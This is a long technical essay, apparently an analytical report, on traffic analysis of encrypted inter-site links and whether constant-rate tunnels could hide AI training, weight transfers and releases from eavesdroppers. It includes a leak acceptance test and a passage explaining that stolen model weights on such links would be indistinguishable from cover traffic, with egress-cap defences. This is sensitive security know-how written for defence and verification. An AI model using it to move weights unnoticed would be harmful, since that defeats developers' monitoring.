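Blocking or delaying pings doesn't help if the gateway still promptly answers other messages from strangers. Mehta and colleagues point out that how long a server takes to answer a connection attempt can depend on what it is doing for other users, even if it refuses the connection. For that reason, Pacer accepts only clients that already share a secret key with the server. An IPsec gateway that answers key-exchange requests from strangers could have the same weakness.

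Delaying the tunnel's own packets reveals much less. If gateway A sends on a fixed schedule, an attacker who delays its packets by a second changes when gateway B receives them, but not when either gateway sends. The computers at each end may respond to the delay by sending data more slowly, but the gateways replace the missing data with padding.

An attacker who drops packets should learn just as little in constant-rate mode. IP-TFS doesn't resend lost outer packets, and if computers inside the sites resend lost data, it travels in slots that the gateway would have filled anyway. A design that acknowledges or resends packets itself must treat padding exactly like data, or dropped packets will reveal which packets are dummies, as in Sabzi and colleagues' example. Mehta and colleagues add padding above the layer that handles acknowledgements, so that padding gets the same responses as real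 data.

In congestion-controlled mode, an attacker can force the rate down by dropping packets or blocking the receiver's reports. This disrupts the service but doesn't reveal the load, since the sender reacts the same way whether the tunnel is full or empty.

People's reactions to an outage may reveal more. If an attacker cuts the link for ten minutes during a large transfer, someone may telephone the other site or start up a spare line, while an outage on an idle link may go unnoticed. The operator can guard against this by basing the response on lost outer packets, which the gateway can count even when they are all dummies. An automatic circuit breaker that shuts down the tunnel also needs a safe fallback. If the gateways switch to ordinary encryption, an attacker can expose the traffic pattern by dropping enough packets.

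Meier and colleagues describe another attack, by someone who controls a computer at each end of the link. Suppose Ditto alternates between 500- and 1,500-byte slots and sends 100 packets per second. The attacker sends 50 large packets per second, enough to fill every large slot. If some go missing or arrive late, other people must be sending large packets too. No schedule on the outer link can prevent this, because the attacker measures the queue inside the gateway. The researchers suggest looking for such unusual traffic, and an operator could also reserve a fixed share of the slots for each group of users.

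### An acceptance test

An operator can check a new link for many of these leaks by changing the load inside it and looking for any effect outside. The procedure below adapts the 2003 experiments to a working link:

1. Attach an independent hardware recorder to the line beside the sending gateway, where other traffic can't blur the timing.
2. Run the inner load at zero, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of capacity, and switch it suddenly between idle and full. Use both small and large packets.
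3. Repeat each load many times in random order, so that a change in room temperature, for example, doesn't look like an effect of the load.
4. Repeat the test in the other direction, with both directions busy, and while dropping packets and pinging the gateways.

The operator then compares the recordings.

| What to compare | What a sound constant-rate link shows |
|---|---|
| Packet sizes | The same size or repeating pattern at every load, without exceptions |
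| Volume | The same number of packets per second, and per millisecond on fast links |
| Intervals | The same average, variance, entropy and order of gaps at every load, within the measurement error |
| Readable header fields | Sequence numbers that rise by one, and no other changes linked to the load |

If the link uses a randomised timer, its packet counts will vary, but they should vary in the same way at every load.

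Comparing averages isn't enough, as the 2003 results show, so the operator should also train a classifier on half of the recordings and test whether it can identify the load in the other half. The test needs many trials. If the classifier is right in 100 out of 200 trials with two equally likely loads, its true accuracy could still be as high as 57 per cent. After 10,000 trials, the margin of error is about one percentage point.

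Even 57 per cent accuracy would indicate a serious leak on a link that runs for years. If each test used ten seconds of traffic and the errors were independent, an attacker could combine the 360 results from one hour and tell an idle hour from a busy one more than 99 per cent of the time. *Using covert channels to evaluate the effectiveness of flow confidentiality measures* (Graham, Zhu and colleagues, 2005) measures such flaws as the capacity of a covert channel. By that measure, a classifier that is right 57 per cent of the time, whether the link is idle or busy, gets about 0.014 bits from each ten-second recording, or about 5 bits per hour.

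If the outer traffic changes with the load in repeated tests, the link leaks, even if nobody has yet found a way to use the difference. A pass shows only that any effect on the features tested was too small to detect with that equipment, at those loads and in that time. An eavesdropper who records 100 times as many packets can detect a difference in variance about a tenth as large. The test may also miss rare events, such as a key change or a power supply failure, and it doesn't cover changes an operator might make before a busy week.

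The operator therefore also needs to check the gateway's code or design for anything that lets the queue affect the sending time, and to record every change to its settings. The test is worth repeating after each software update, because a new network driver can change the timing even if the configuration stays the same.

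## What does AI training send between sites?

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. Some developers now split training across several data centres, partly because few places can supply enough electricity for all the chips. The links between these sites carry much larger and more regular transfers than an office produces.

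There are four kinds of transfer. The table gives illustrative figures for a model with one trillion parameters.

| Transfer | Size | Rhythm | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation during training | 0.5 to 2 terabytes per exchange | Every few seconds to every 45 minutes or so | About equal both ways |
| Checkpoints and finished weights | 2 to 12 terabytes | At intervals during training, and once at the end | One way |
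| Training data | About 120 terabytes of text | Before training, or slowly throughout | One way, towards the chips |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 gigabytes to 1.1 terabytes of weights out, perhaps 2 gigabytes of samples back | Every few minutes | Both ways, but very unequal |

### Synchronisation at every step

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a small change to every parameter. If two sites train one model, each can keep a full copy and process half the batch. They then exchange their changes and average them, so both copies stay identical.

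Let N be the number of parameters, b the bits sent for each one, t the length of a step in seconds and H the number of steps between exchanges. Each site sends at an average rate of

N × b ÷ (H × t).

At two bytes per parameter, one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table is an illustration that assumes 10-second steps, not a measurement of any real run.

| How the two sites exchange updates | Data each way | Time between exchanges | Average rate each way |
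|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 10 seconds | 1.6 terabits per second |
| Every 100 steps, two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 1,000 seconds | 16 gigabits per second |
| Every 100 steps, four bits per parameter | 0.5 terabytes | 1,000 seconds | 4 gigabits per second |

Some systems use four bytes per parameter, which would double the first two rates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), for example, counts 128 gigabytes of changes for a model with 32 billion parameters.

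The traffic is uneven, which the averages don't show. If the sites compute for 10 seconds and then stop to exchange updates, their expensive chips do nothing during the exchange. To keep that pause to half a second, the link would have to carry 2 terabytes in that time, or 32 terabits per second. It would then sit idle for the next 10 seconds.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger, hypothetical case. In it, 23 data centres beside existing power plants in the eastern United States train a model with 72 trillion parameters, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites pass their updates around a ring in both directions, so each link carries about one model's worth of data each way per exchange, however many sites there are. With links of 6,000 terabits per second, an exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, including 24 milliseconds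 for light to travel the route. The sites would process a batch in about five seconds, so each link would be busy about 4 per cent of the time.

Sites can smooth out the bursts by sending some results while they are still calculating others. But *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) reports that training across data centres repeatedly saturates the links between them, because all the chips send at once. Meta gave up on one standard method of congestion control after failing to tune it for this traffic.

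### Synchronising less often

The second and third rows of the table rely on a method called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then exchange only the accumulated change. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the method's inventors went up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of participants, and going from one to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the computing power by a third.

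Contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, together over the internet. Their machines alternated between working separately for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and synchronising for seven minutes. At one byte per parameter, each update was 10 gigabytes.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the size of each burst. Our two sites would still have to exchange 2 terabytes after 100 steps, which takes 160 seconds on a 100-gigabit link. A later version divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google experiments with 24 fragments, in which each site sent one fragment and received one at every step while training continued. With a trillion parameters of two bytes each and 10-second steps, each site would send an average of 83 gigabytes per step, or 67 gigabits per second.

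The traffic pattern depends partly on how the developers split up the model. The earlier approach split it between layers, the stages through which a model passes its data. If the model has fewer layers than there are steps in the cycle, this leaves some steps with nothing to send. The Google team instead packed smaller pieces into fragments of nearly equal size, which had little effect on the model's quality. In the models with 5 and 9 billion parameters, however, the embedding layer, a table that turns words into numbers, stayed in its own, much larger fragment. A link carrying those fragments would show an unusually large burst once every 24 steps.

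The team also found that four bits per parameter worked about as well as 16 when the sites combined their changes, but one or two bits did unacceptable damage.

### What developers have built

The capacities that Microsoft and Google have described differ by a factor of roughly 100,000. Microsoft's "AI WAN", a dedicated optical network for its Fairwater data centres, has the largest capacity. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a direct connection between the first two sites, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* In *Multicluster training*, Lockwood quotes Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, as saying the network supports up to 400 terabits, presumably per second. The 1.6 terabits per second in our example would use 0.4 per cent of that, but Guthrie was describing the whole network, and Microsoft's announcement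 gives no rate for the link between the two sites.

The network carries more than synchronisation traffic. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that the network supports work including initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of artificial training data. It also connects the Fairwater sites to older supercomputers. Microsoft laid more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year, which suggests that it expects to need a lot of capacity but doesn't show how full any of the fibre is.

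At the low end, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions using 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. At those rates, sending all the model's weights at two bytes each would take between 38 and 96 seconds. In a separate simulation with eight data centres, conventional synchronisation needed 198 gigabits per second, while the paper's method needed 0.84.

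A 12-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, so the test doesn't prove that the largest developers train this way. According to Epoch AI, Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models using conventional synchronisation between nearby buildings. NVIDIA tested a similar approach on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another model that one developer trained at several sites.

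### Checkpoints, finished weights and training data

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run that the developer can resume from after a failure. It contains the weights and, with common training methods, two running averages for each parameter. If each of these three numbers takes four bytes, a trillion-parameter checkpoint is 12 terabytes. Copying it to another site takes 16 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. There seem to be no public figures for how often developers do this. An hourly copy would average 27 gigabits per second, more than the synchronisation in the second row of the table above.

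Finished weights are smaller (2 terabytes in our example), and the developer sends them once to each site that will run the model. An eavesdropper who sees transfers of the same size go to a dozen data centres in one evening might reasonably guess that a release is coming.

Training data can be the least conspicuous transfer even when it is the largest in total. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with two trillion parameters, on more than 30 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At four bytes each, 30 trillion tokens take up 120 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link could carry in under three hours. Spread over a 100-day run, that averages only 0.11 gigabits per second. Each site needs only its own share of the data and can receive it weeks in advance. Images and video would take up far more space.

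Inside a data centre, these transfers usually run on their own network. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes a "frontend" network, for training data, checkpoints and management, from the "backend" network that connects the chips. If an operator also separates the two between sites, an eavesdropper can measure the traffic on each without the other's mixed in.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers usually go on to improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. These attempts, called samples, can come from chips far from the trainer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, describes clusters in the United States and Europe.

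The trainer has to keep sending those clusters its latest weights. A full set is 1.1 terabytes, according to *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* by Fireworks AI, which supplied the system for Composer 2. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* explains that this is a trillion parameters at one byte each.

The trainer can usually send much less by listing only the weights that changed. Fireworks found that more than 98 per cent of the weights were identical from one version to the next. Reinforcement learning changes each weight only slightly, and most of these changes disappear when the system rounds the weights to 16 bits. In Fireworks' example, the list of changed weights averaged about 22 gigabytes, or 2 per cent of the full set. The trainer still sends a full set occasionally. Fireworks reports a saving of about 94 per cent over 50 updates, which is what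 two full sets and 48 lists of changes would give.

Other papers report similar reductions. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) shrank updates by a factor of 60 to 101 for models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) shrank them by a factor of 79 for an 8-billion-parameter model, on a system spanning up to four regions.

Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) reports that training steps for trillion-parameter models take less than five minutes, and each step produces new weights. At one update every five minutes, sending the full set of weights would average 29 gigabits per second, and sending only a list of changes would average 0.6. The traffic would come in short bursts. For Composer 2, for example, all the training chips upload at once and use the cluster's entire outgoing bandwidth.

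Text samples need little bandwidth to send back. Suppose a step uses 10,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, and each token takes 10 bytes, including some data on how likely the model was to choose it. That makes 2 gigabytes, or 53 megabits per second over five minutes. The clusters can keep generating samples with slightly outdated weights while new ones arrive, so this traffic may be fairly steady.

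### What the pattern would show

The table lists some patterns an eavesdropper might see if two sites use MACsec or an ordinary IPsec tunnel, without padding, and one training run is the only traffic on the link.

| On the wire | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Equal bursts in both directions every 10 seconds | Synchronisation, probably once per step |
| The same bursts, but 12 seconds apart | Slower steps, perhaps because some chips have failed |
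| No bursts for 20 minutes, then a transfer of several terabytes one way, then bursts again | A failure, followed by a restart from saved data |
| Large bursts one way every few minutes, with a thin, steady stream coming back | Reinforcement learning |

Bursts reveal the length of a step only if the sites exchange data at every step. An eavesdropper on INTELLECT-1 could have timed the 38 minutes of separate work but not counted the 100 steps in it. Google's fragments would reveal the length of a step, and the large embedding fragment would also reveal the 24-step cycle.

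Pauses can also hint at the number of chips. The Decoupled DiLoCo team uses a simple rule for a run that stops whenever a chip fails:

time between stops = average time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips.

The team assumes in its simulations that each chip fails once a year. At that rate, an eavesdropper who saw the traffic stop every 53 minutes would estimate that about 10,000 chips were in use. The estimate is crude because the eavesdropper doesn't know the real failure rate and some failures won't interrupt the traffic. In the team's design, the other sites keep running when one fails. The failed site stops sending and later copies the current state from another site, so an observer could tell which one failed.

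An observer can estimate a range for the model's size from the size of the bursts. If each site sends 2 terabytes per exchange, the model has half a trillion parameters at four bytes each, one trillion at two bytes, or four trillion at four bits. Four trillion is a reasonable maximum if the sites send a change for every parameter, given the damage that lower precision did in Google's tests. The model could be larger if they send only the largest changes, as some low-communication methods do. The minimum of half a trillion is more reliable, because few systems would send more than four bytes per parameter over an expensive link.

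All of this gets harder if the link also carries backups, customers' data or a second training run.

### Has anyone recognised training this way?

No one seems to have published a study identifying AI training from traffic on an encrypted long-distance link. The closest evidence comes from inside data centres and from small models on Wi-Fi.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system to help the operator of a shared training platform find faults without looking into its customers' jobs. The system uses records from network switches, which list the source, destination, size and time of each data flow but not its contents. From one minute of records, it identified 19 separate training jobs on 2,880 chips. It also timed the steps of a job on 1,024 chips to within 0.3 per cent by looking for the burst of synchronisation that ends each step.

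An eavesdropper between two sites would have less information than Jiang and colleagues, who knew that the chips were used for training and separated the jobs by seeing which chips communicated with each other. A tunnel hides the chips' addresses. But finding the training steps depends mainly on the gaps between bursts, which a tunnel without padding leaves visible, so that part of the method would probably work on a link that carried a single job.

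Wi-Fi experiments suggest that traffic can also reveal the type of model. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, distinguished two types of small model without error, but they ran everything on one computer and tested only 23 recordings, too few to rule out a true error rate of about 12 per cent. In a later, larger test, *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two laptops and a miniature computer, and recorded the encrypted Wi-Fi traffic for about five minutes at a time. Their classifier scored over 98 per cent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and up to 91 per cent when the traffic could also come from something unfamiliar. The attacker could see each device's address and knew that each device trained only one model.

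In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) identified with about 98 per cent accuracy which of 18 programs was running, but their spy program had to run on the same multi-chip machine.

None of these operators was trying to hide anything. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered governments that might train models in secret. They expected that outside measurements, such as power consumption, would rarely be enough to tell what a data centre's chips were doing. They were more hopeful about physically limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that a group could send out answers to users but not training updates. This relies on training updates taking more bandwidth than answers, which is the same difference an eavesdropper would look for, and methods such as DiLoCo make it smaller.

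## Could constant-rate links hide AI training transfers?

A constant-rate link can hide the rhythm of a training run almost completely, including its pauses and restarts. It can also hide when a single large transfer happened, if the link was already running at a high enough rate. It hides the scale of the activity much less well, because anyone who taps the line can measure its rate, and anyone can look at the buildings and power lines at each end.

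The bandwidth needed to hide training transfers depends on what the sites send. The examples below use a model with one trillion parameters, whose weights fill 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

### Synchronising at every step

Suppose two sites on their own fibre each send the other 2 terabytes after every 10-second step, an average of 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reaches a similar figure for a real model, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Each exchange would be 1.34 terabytes, and the paper also assumes steps of about 10 seconds.

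If the chips stop work during the exchange, they are idle exactly when the link is busy. With c seconds of computing and x seconds of exchanging,

share of time the chips are idle = utilisation of the link = x ÷ (c + x).

An operator who wants to keep its chips busy therefore has to buy a link that is idle most of the time, whether or not anyone is monitoring the traffic. Filling the idle time takes c/x bits of cover traffic for each real bit.

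| Link rate (terabits per second) | Time to exchange 2 terabytes | Chips idle, and link in use | Bits of cover per real bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 10 seconds | 50% | 1 |
| 3.2 | 5 seconds | 33% | 2 |
| 8 | 2 seconds | 17% | 5 |
| 32 | 0.5 seconds | 5% | 20 |

Epoch AI's plan for 23 connected data centres allowed synchronisation to take at most 5 per cent as long as the computing, which corresponds to the last row. The link would carry twenty bits of cover for every real bit, but the cover would use capacity the operator has already bought to keep the chips working.

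The fibre is cheap compared with the chips. Epoch AI assumes that a pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, so one pair could provide the 32 terabits per second with 40 channels. It estimates that burying cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre, or roughly $60 million for the 700 miles between Microsoft's first two Fairwater sites. Based on its other figures, the chips and racks for a 100-megawatt site would cost about $1.5 billion.

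At 32 terabits per second, the practical method is to encrypt the optical signal, including when it is idle. With one encryptor for each 100-gigabit stream, the 40 channels would need 320 encryptors at each end. No published test has run gateways that pad packets and add dummy packets at close to this speed.

An eavesdropper would see 40 channels of steady ciphertext. The constant rate would hide the 10-second beat, any slowdown to 12 seconds, and any halt after a failure. It would also hide the switch from initial training to reinforcement learning, which on an ordinary link would cut the traffic to a small fraction of its former level. The encryptors have to keep running when the chips stop, so they need a power supply that doesn't fail with the rest of the site.

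Training is also an unusually hard test of a constant-rate gateway because the load swings between zero and full every few seconds, at regular intervals, for weeks. If a full load delayed packets even slightly, an eavesdropper who guessed the period could line up thousands of cycles and average them. Averaging a day's worth, about 8,200 cycles of 10.5 seconds, would reduce random noise by a factor of about 90. An acceptance test for such a link should include a load that switches on and off at the same period as the training steps. Optical encryption is safer here because the line's clock runs at the same speed whatever the load.

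### Occasional synchronisation on a 100-gigabit link

With DiLoCo, the sites might exchange their 2 terabytes only once every 100 steps. That averages 16 gigabits per second, which would fit inside a constant 100-gigabit link with 5.25 bits of cover for each real bit. The eavesdropper could no longer see the exchanges, which happen every 17 minutes or so, or count them.

A constant-rate link carries each exchange about as fast as an ordinary link of the same speed would, so the cover traffic doesn't delay the chips. But they could sit idle if an operator chooses a low rate to save on cover traffic. The table shows what that idle time would cost for two 100-megawatt sites, assuming 1,000 seconds of computing between exchanges and chips that wait for each exchange to finish. It again uses Epoch AI's figures. The equipment would cost about $3.1 billion, or $1.7 million a day if the owner writes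 it off over five years.

| Constant rate (gigabits per second) | Time to exchange 2 terabytes | Chips idle | Cost of idle chips per day | Bits of cover per real bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 minutes | 44% | $750,000 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 160 seconds | 14% | $230,000 | 6.25 |
| 400 | 40 seconds | 4% | $64,000 | 25 |
| 1,600 | 10 seconds | 1% | $17,000 | 100 |

The rate with the least cover traffic is by far the most expensive. Moving from 100 to 400 gigabits per second would save more than $160,000 a day in idle chips. The extra rent would be about $35,000 a month if the operator leased the link at the $12,000 a month TeleGeography reported between Miami and São Paulo and paid the higher of Schult's two price ratios for the upgrade. Microsoft gives the same reason for building a fast network between its sites, saying that one slow part of the process leaves the rest of the chips idle.

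Researchers have tried to reduce the waiting in other ways. *GeoMesh* (2026) describes a system for training across distant sites, where chips may wait either for slower machines or for the network. Letting sites carry on without waiting for one another helps with slow machines, but the sites then apply out-of-date changes to the model. In the paper's comparison, this raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 11.7 per cent for the same amount of training data. Chips still wait for the network, so *GeoMesh* compresses what the sites send.

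Compression also shortens the exchange on a constant-rate link. At four bits per parameter, it shrinks to 0.5 terabytes and takes 40 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. Sites that send the data in fragments while training continues, as in Google's experiments, may not have to wait. The 100-gigabit link would then be fast enough, with most of its capacity free for other work.

Nearly all the cover traffic would be dummy packets that fill the time between exchanges, with very little padding inside packets that carry data. A large transfer consists almost entirely of full-size packets, and Meier and colleagues describe packets of equal size as the best case for Ditto because they already follow a constant pattern. With IP-TFS and 1,500-byte outer packets, 2 terabytes would fill about 1.39 billion packets. If data were always waiting to be sent, only the last packet would need padding.

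Sites with their own fibre also meet Hopps's condition for keeping a tunnel at a constant rate during congestion. On a shared network, the tunnel might have to slow down, and the chips would wait longer.

### One set of finished weights

When training ends, one site might send the finished weights to another over the same constant 100-gigabit link. The transfer time depends on what else the link is carrying. The last column accounts for headers, assuming IP-TFS with 1,500-byte packets.

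| Other real traffic (gigabits per second) | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time with headers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 seconds | 171 seconds |
| 16 (occasional synchronisation, spread evenly) | 190 seconds | 206 seconds |
| 70 | 8.9 minutes | 11.2 minutes |

On a link with ordinary encryption, the transfer would appear as a continuous block of traffic in one direction, lasting nearly three minutes if the link carried nothing else. Padding the file with Padmé would obscure its exact size, but an eavesdropper would still see the block. On the constant-rate link, the eavesdropper records 12.5 gigabytes every second before, during and after the transfer.

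The eavesdropper does learn an upper limit on how much real data the link could have carried. A 100-gigabit link can carry 1,080 terabytes a day, enough for 540 copies of the weights, so the limit rules out almost nothing. A slow link reveals more. At a constant 100 megabits per second, the eavesdropper would know that a full copy needed at least 44 hours.

If the link existed only to carry one set of weights a day, it would send 539 bits of cover for each real bit. An operator who could wait a day for the weights to arrive would need a link of only 185 megabits per second. But large data centres usually have fast links for other reasons, and the transfer then replaces dummy packets that the gateway would have sent anyway.

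Hiding a release is harder, because the developer may send the same weights to a dozen data centres in one evening. The link to each one has to run at a constant rate. If even one link doesn't, a 2-terabyte burst on it reveals the transfer.

### What remains visible about a training site

Meier and colleagues acknowledge that an eavesdropper with access to several links and some background knowledge can derive an upper limit on the total traffic. For example, an eavesdropper could add up the rates of a site's four constant 100-gigabit links and work out that the site can't send more than 4,320 terabytes a day.

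The limit can also rule out training that synchronises two sites at every step. For a trillion-parameter model with 10-second steps, that would take 1.6 terabits per second at two bytes per parameter, and 400 gigabits per second even at four bits, so a link of 100 gigabits per second would be too slow.

The endpoints and the construction between them are also visible. Microsoft announced that its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites were connected, and that the fibre for its AI network had increased the company's total fibre mileage by more than 25 per cent in a year. A company that announced nothing would still need permits to dig, and Epoch AI expects permitting to be complicated for a route that crosses state lines.

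However, an observer can infer little about the rate from a new cable. Epoch AI estimates that the materials for a cable with 120 pairs of fibres cost about $6,700 per kilometre, or 11 per cent of the total with installation. An operator that has to dig anyway can therefore lay far more fibre than it needs at little extra cost. Looking for new cable would also miss some routes, since Microsoft acquired some of its fibre years ago and repurposed it.

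Power is a better guide to the scale of a site. By Epoch AI's figures, 300 megawatts could supply about 1,530 racks of 72 chips each, or 110,000 chips. Nearly all that electricity becomes heat, so a site that uses more power also needs more cooling equipment. An observer can often estimate power and cooling without access to the fibre. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, uses satellite images and permits to estimate the computing power, electricity use and construction dates of individual sites. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites, which had an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

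Even if a constant-rate link hides when training data is sent, someone who could measure the site's electricity supply might be able to time the training steps. Thousands of chips that compute together and then wait together draw power in waves, unless the site smooths them out. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, Microsoft and its partners do this by shaping the work in software, limiting the chips' power and storing energy on site.

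The overall level of power use is less informative about what the chips are doing. Epoch AI notes that training draws fairly predictable power, while the power used for research and serving users fluctuates much more. So a long record might suggest which kind of work was under way, although Scher and Thiergart doubted that power measurements would be enough. An outsider may therefore have a good estimate of how many chips a site has but only a weak estimate of how many are training a model.

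### When the rate is itself a clue

A perfect constant-rate link tells the eavesdropper nothing about its load, but somebody chose to build that link at that rate. The choice can be evidence about its purpose. By Bayes' rule, the odds that two sites are training a model together change as follows:

odds after seeing the link = odds before × P(such a link | they train together) ÷ P(such a link | they don't).

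Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all pairs of sites that train together had a link of at least 10 terabits per second, but only one in 100 other pairs did. Seeing such a link between two sites would multiply the odds that they train together by 50. If 90 per cent of the training pairs and 60 per cent of the others had a 100-gigabit link, seeing one would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

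The 32-terabit link from the first example has about a sixth of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that Epoch AI puts at 200 terabits per second. Such a link would be hard to explain between two isolated sites with no customers nearby, but less surprising between two large cloud regions. Microsoft's Fairwater network also supports its Copilot products and other AI work, so even a very fast link there might not be carrying a training run at a given moment.

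A 100-gigabit link is ordinary almost anywhere a cloud company operates. It has 1/4,000 of the capacity that Lockwood reports for Microsoft's AI network, and Google's experiment across four regions needed even less capacity than that link provides.

The constant rate can also draw attention. If a company has 50 ordinary tunnels and one whose traffic rate never varies, an eavesdropper will probably take an interest in that one. Optical encryption avoids this if the company uses it on all its long-distance links, because a busy link and a nearly empty one then look alike.

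### Stolen weights look like cover traffic

A company that hides its traffic from eavesdroppers also hides it from its own monitoring equipment, if that equipment sits outside the encryptor. This matters because a model's size is one of the best defences against its theft. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation, and moving them out unnoticed is harder than moving a smaller secret.

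A monitor on the carrier's side of an ordinary link could raise an alarm when 2 unexpected terabytes left the building. On a constant-rate link, the stolen data would replace dummy packets, and the monitor would record the usual 12.5 gigabytes per second. Volume limits and alarms therefore have to be on the unencrypted side, where equipment can distinguish real data from padding. Separate hardware ahead of the gateway is best, because it keeps working if someone tampers with the gateway.

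Some developers already limit outgoing traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "egress bandwidth controls" (limits on the rate at which data leaves a network) among the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 to protect model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments, goes further. It would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the network where hardware caps the outgoing rate. The cap should hold even if nobody notices an attempted theft. The standard also adds bandwidth accounting and checks for unusual traffic.

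Their encryptors are at the edge of each facility, so the cap applies to data before it reaches the encrypted line. They don't specify the cap, which would depend on the size of the model and the threat. The table shows how long 2 terabytes would take to transfer at several rates.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
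| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 16 gigabits per second | 17 minutes |

The last row is the average rate of occasional synchronisation. As Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, a cap works only if the model is much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. But when two sites train together, each exchange can be as large as the weights, so a cap loose enough for that exchange would also let a thief take a full copy in 17 minutes.

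The draft resolves the conflict in favour of security. Each enclave must be in a single facility, no network may connect two enclaves directly, and any transfer above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange updates once a day by moving storage devices between them. Under these rules, neither form of synchronisation described above could run over a link between enclaves, at a constant rate or otherwise.

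They list this as an open question because they aren't sure whether long-distance links can be made safe against such opponents. For links between facilities outside the enclaves, they require two encryptors in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The draft adds its own guidance to NIST's controls on encrypting links and physically guarding cables, but not to SC-8(4), the control on concealing communication patterns. However, it leaves many controls to existing standards.

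A developer that does synchronise over a network can still set useful alarms on the unencrypted side. Synchronisation sends about the same amount of data each way, so staff should investigate if a site has sent 2 terabytes more than it has received without a scheduled transfer. The alarm should travel inside the constant-rate tunnel.

### Agreements that inspectors check by watching traffic

Governments may one day agree to limit or declare large training runs, and several proposals would have inspectors check compliance partly by monitoring network traffic. These proposals generally place the instruments on the data centre's side of the encryption, with the operator's cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that intercept data passing between AI chips, supplemented by satellite images. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O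 Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing instruments between the point where a data centre decrypts incoming traffic and its internal network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin count bytes and packets at the computers that hold the chips. These instruments all measure real traffic before a gateway adds cover traffic, so a data centre could run its outside links at a constant rate to defeat wiretappers and still give inspectors the agreed measurements.
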